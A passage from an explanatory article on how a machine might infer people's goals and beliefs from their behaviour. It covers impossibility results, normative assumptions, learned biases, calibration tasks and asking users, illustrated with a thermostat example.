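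Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and a machine would need some of them too.

### Assuming, calibrating and asking

Gong and Zhang reply that the impossibility result applies when the planner itself is unknown. A learner that assumes people do what is best given their beliefs can't explain their behaviour with a planner that reverses every goal. They concede that several combinations of goal and belief may still fit the same behaviour. The thermostat's ceiling of 18.2% is an example, since two explanations fit the mornings equally well.

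The assumption that people's mistakes come from false beliefs may be wrong, because people make other kinds of mistake. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* also simulated short-sighted people, who undervalue the future and so prefer a nearby stopping point to a better goal further on. A learner that allows only for false beliefs would have to attribute this choice to a belief or preference they don't have.

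*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested whether a program could learn such biases from behaviour, using simulated people whose biases were known. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, told the podcast AXRP (2020) that existing methods assumed people acted optimally, which was clearly false, and that specifying every human bias by hand seemed difficult. Of the work described here, only the coffee study tested inferring goals and beliefs together on real people, with 24 participants.

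Tasks with known goals address this more directly, because they show how a person acts when there is no doubt about what she wants. This approach still assumes that she accepts the goal she has been set. A *Lunar Lander* player who crashed on purpose for fun would appear to misunderstand gravity. Reddy and colleagues tested with 12 players of the game whether this kind of calibration helps a program assist people. They also used it to learn an unknown goal from mistaken behaviour, which worked in simulation but was not tested on people.

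The easiest solution is to ask the user. Suppose the thermostat asks whether a higher setting heats the room faster, and nine people in ten report their own view accurately. If the user says yes, the ceiling on "wants 26" falls from 18.2% to 11%, almost as low as after the calibration task. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's accounts of their own values and rationality change with the order of the questions and the arguments they hear. A question about heating is much easier to answer than one about her own rationality, but it helps only if the designer has thought to ask about the false belief she holds.

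The coffee study and the experiment with Elfie both asked people about their beliefs, but neither tested whether a learner given the answers would infer people's goals more accurately. Shaheen and colleagues have released anonymised results that would allow such a test. A program could try to infer the participants' goal from their feedback, first without their ratings of how likely Elfie was to slip and then with them. Both inferences could be checked against the true goal, which the researchers set.
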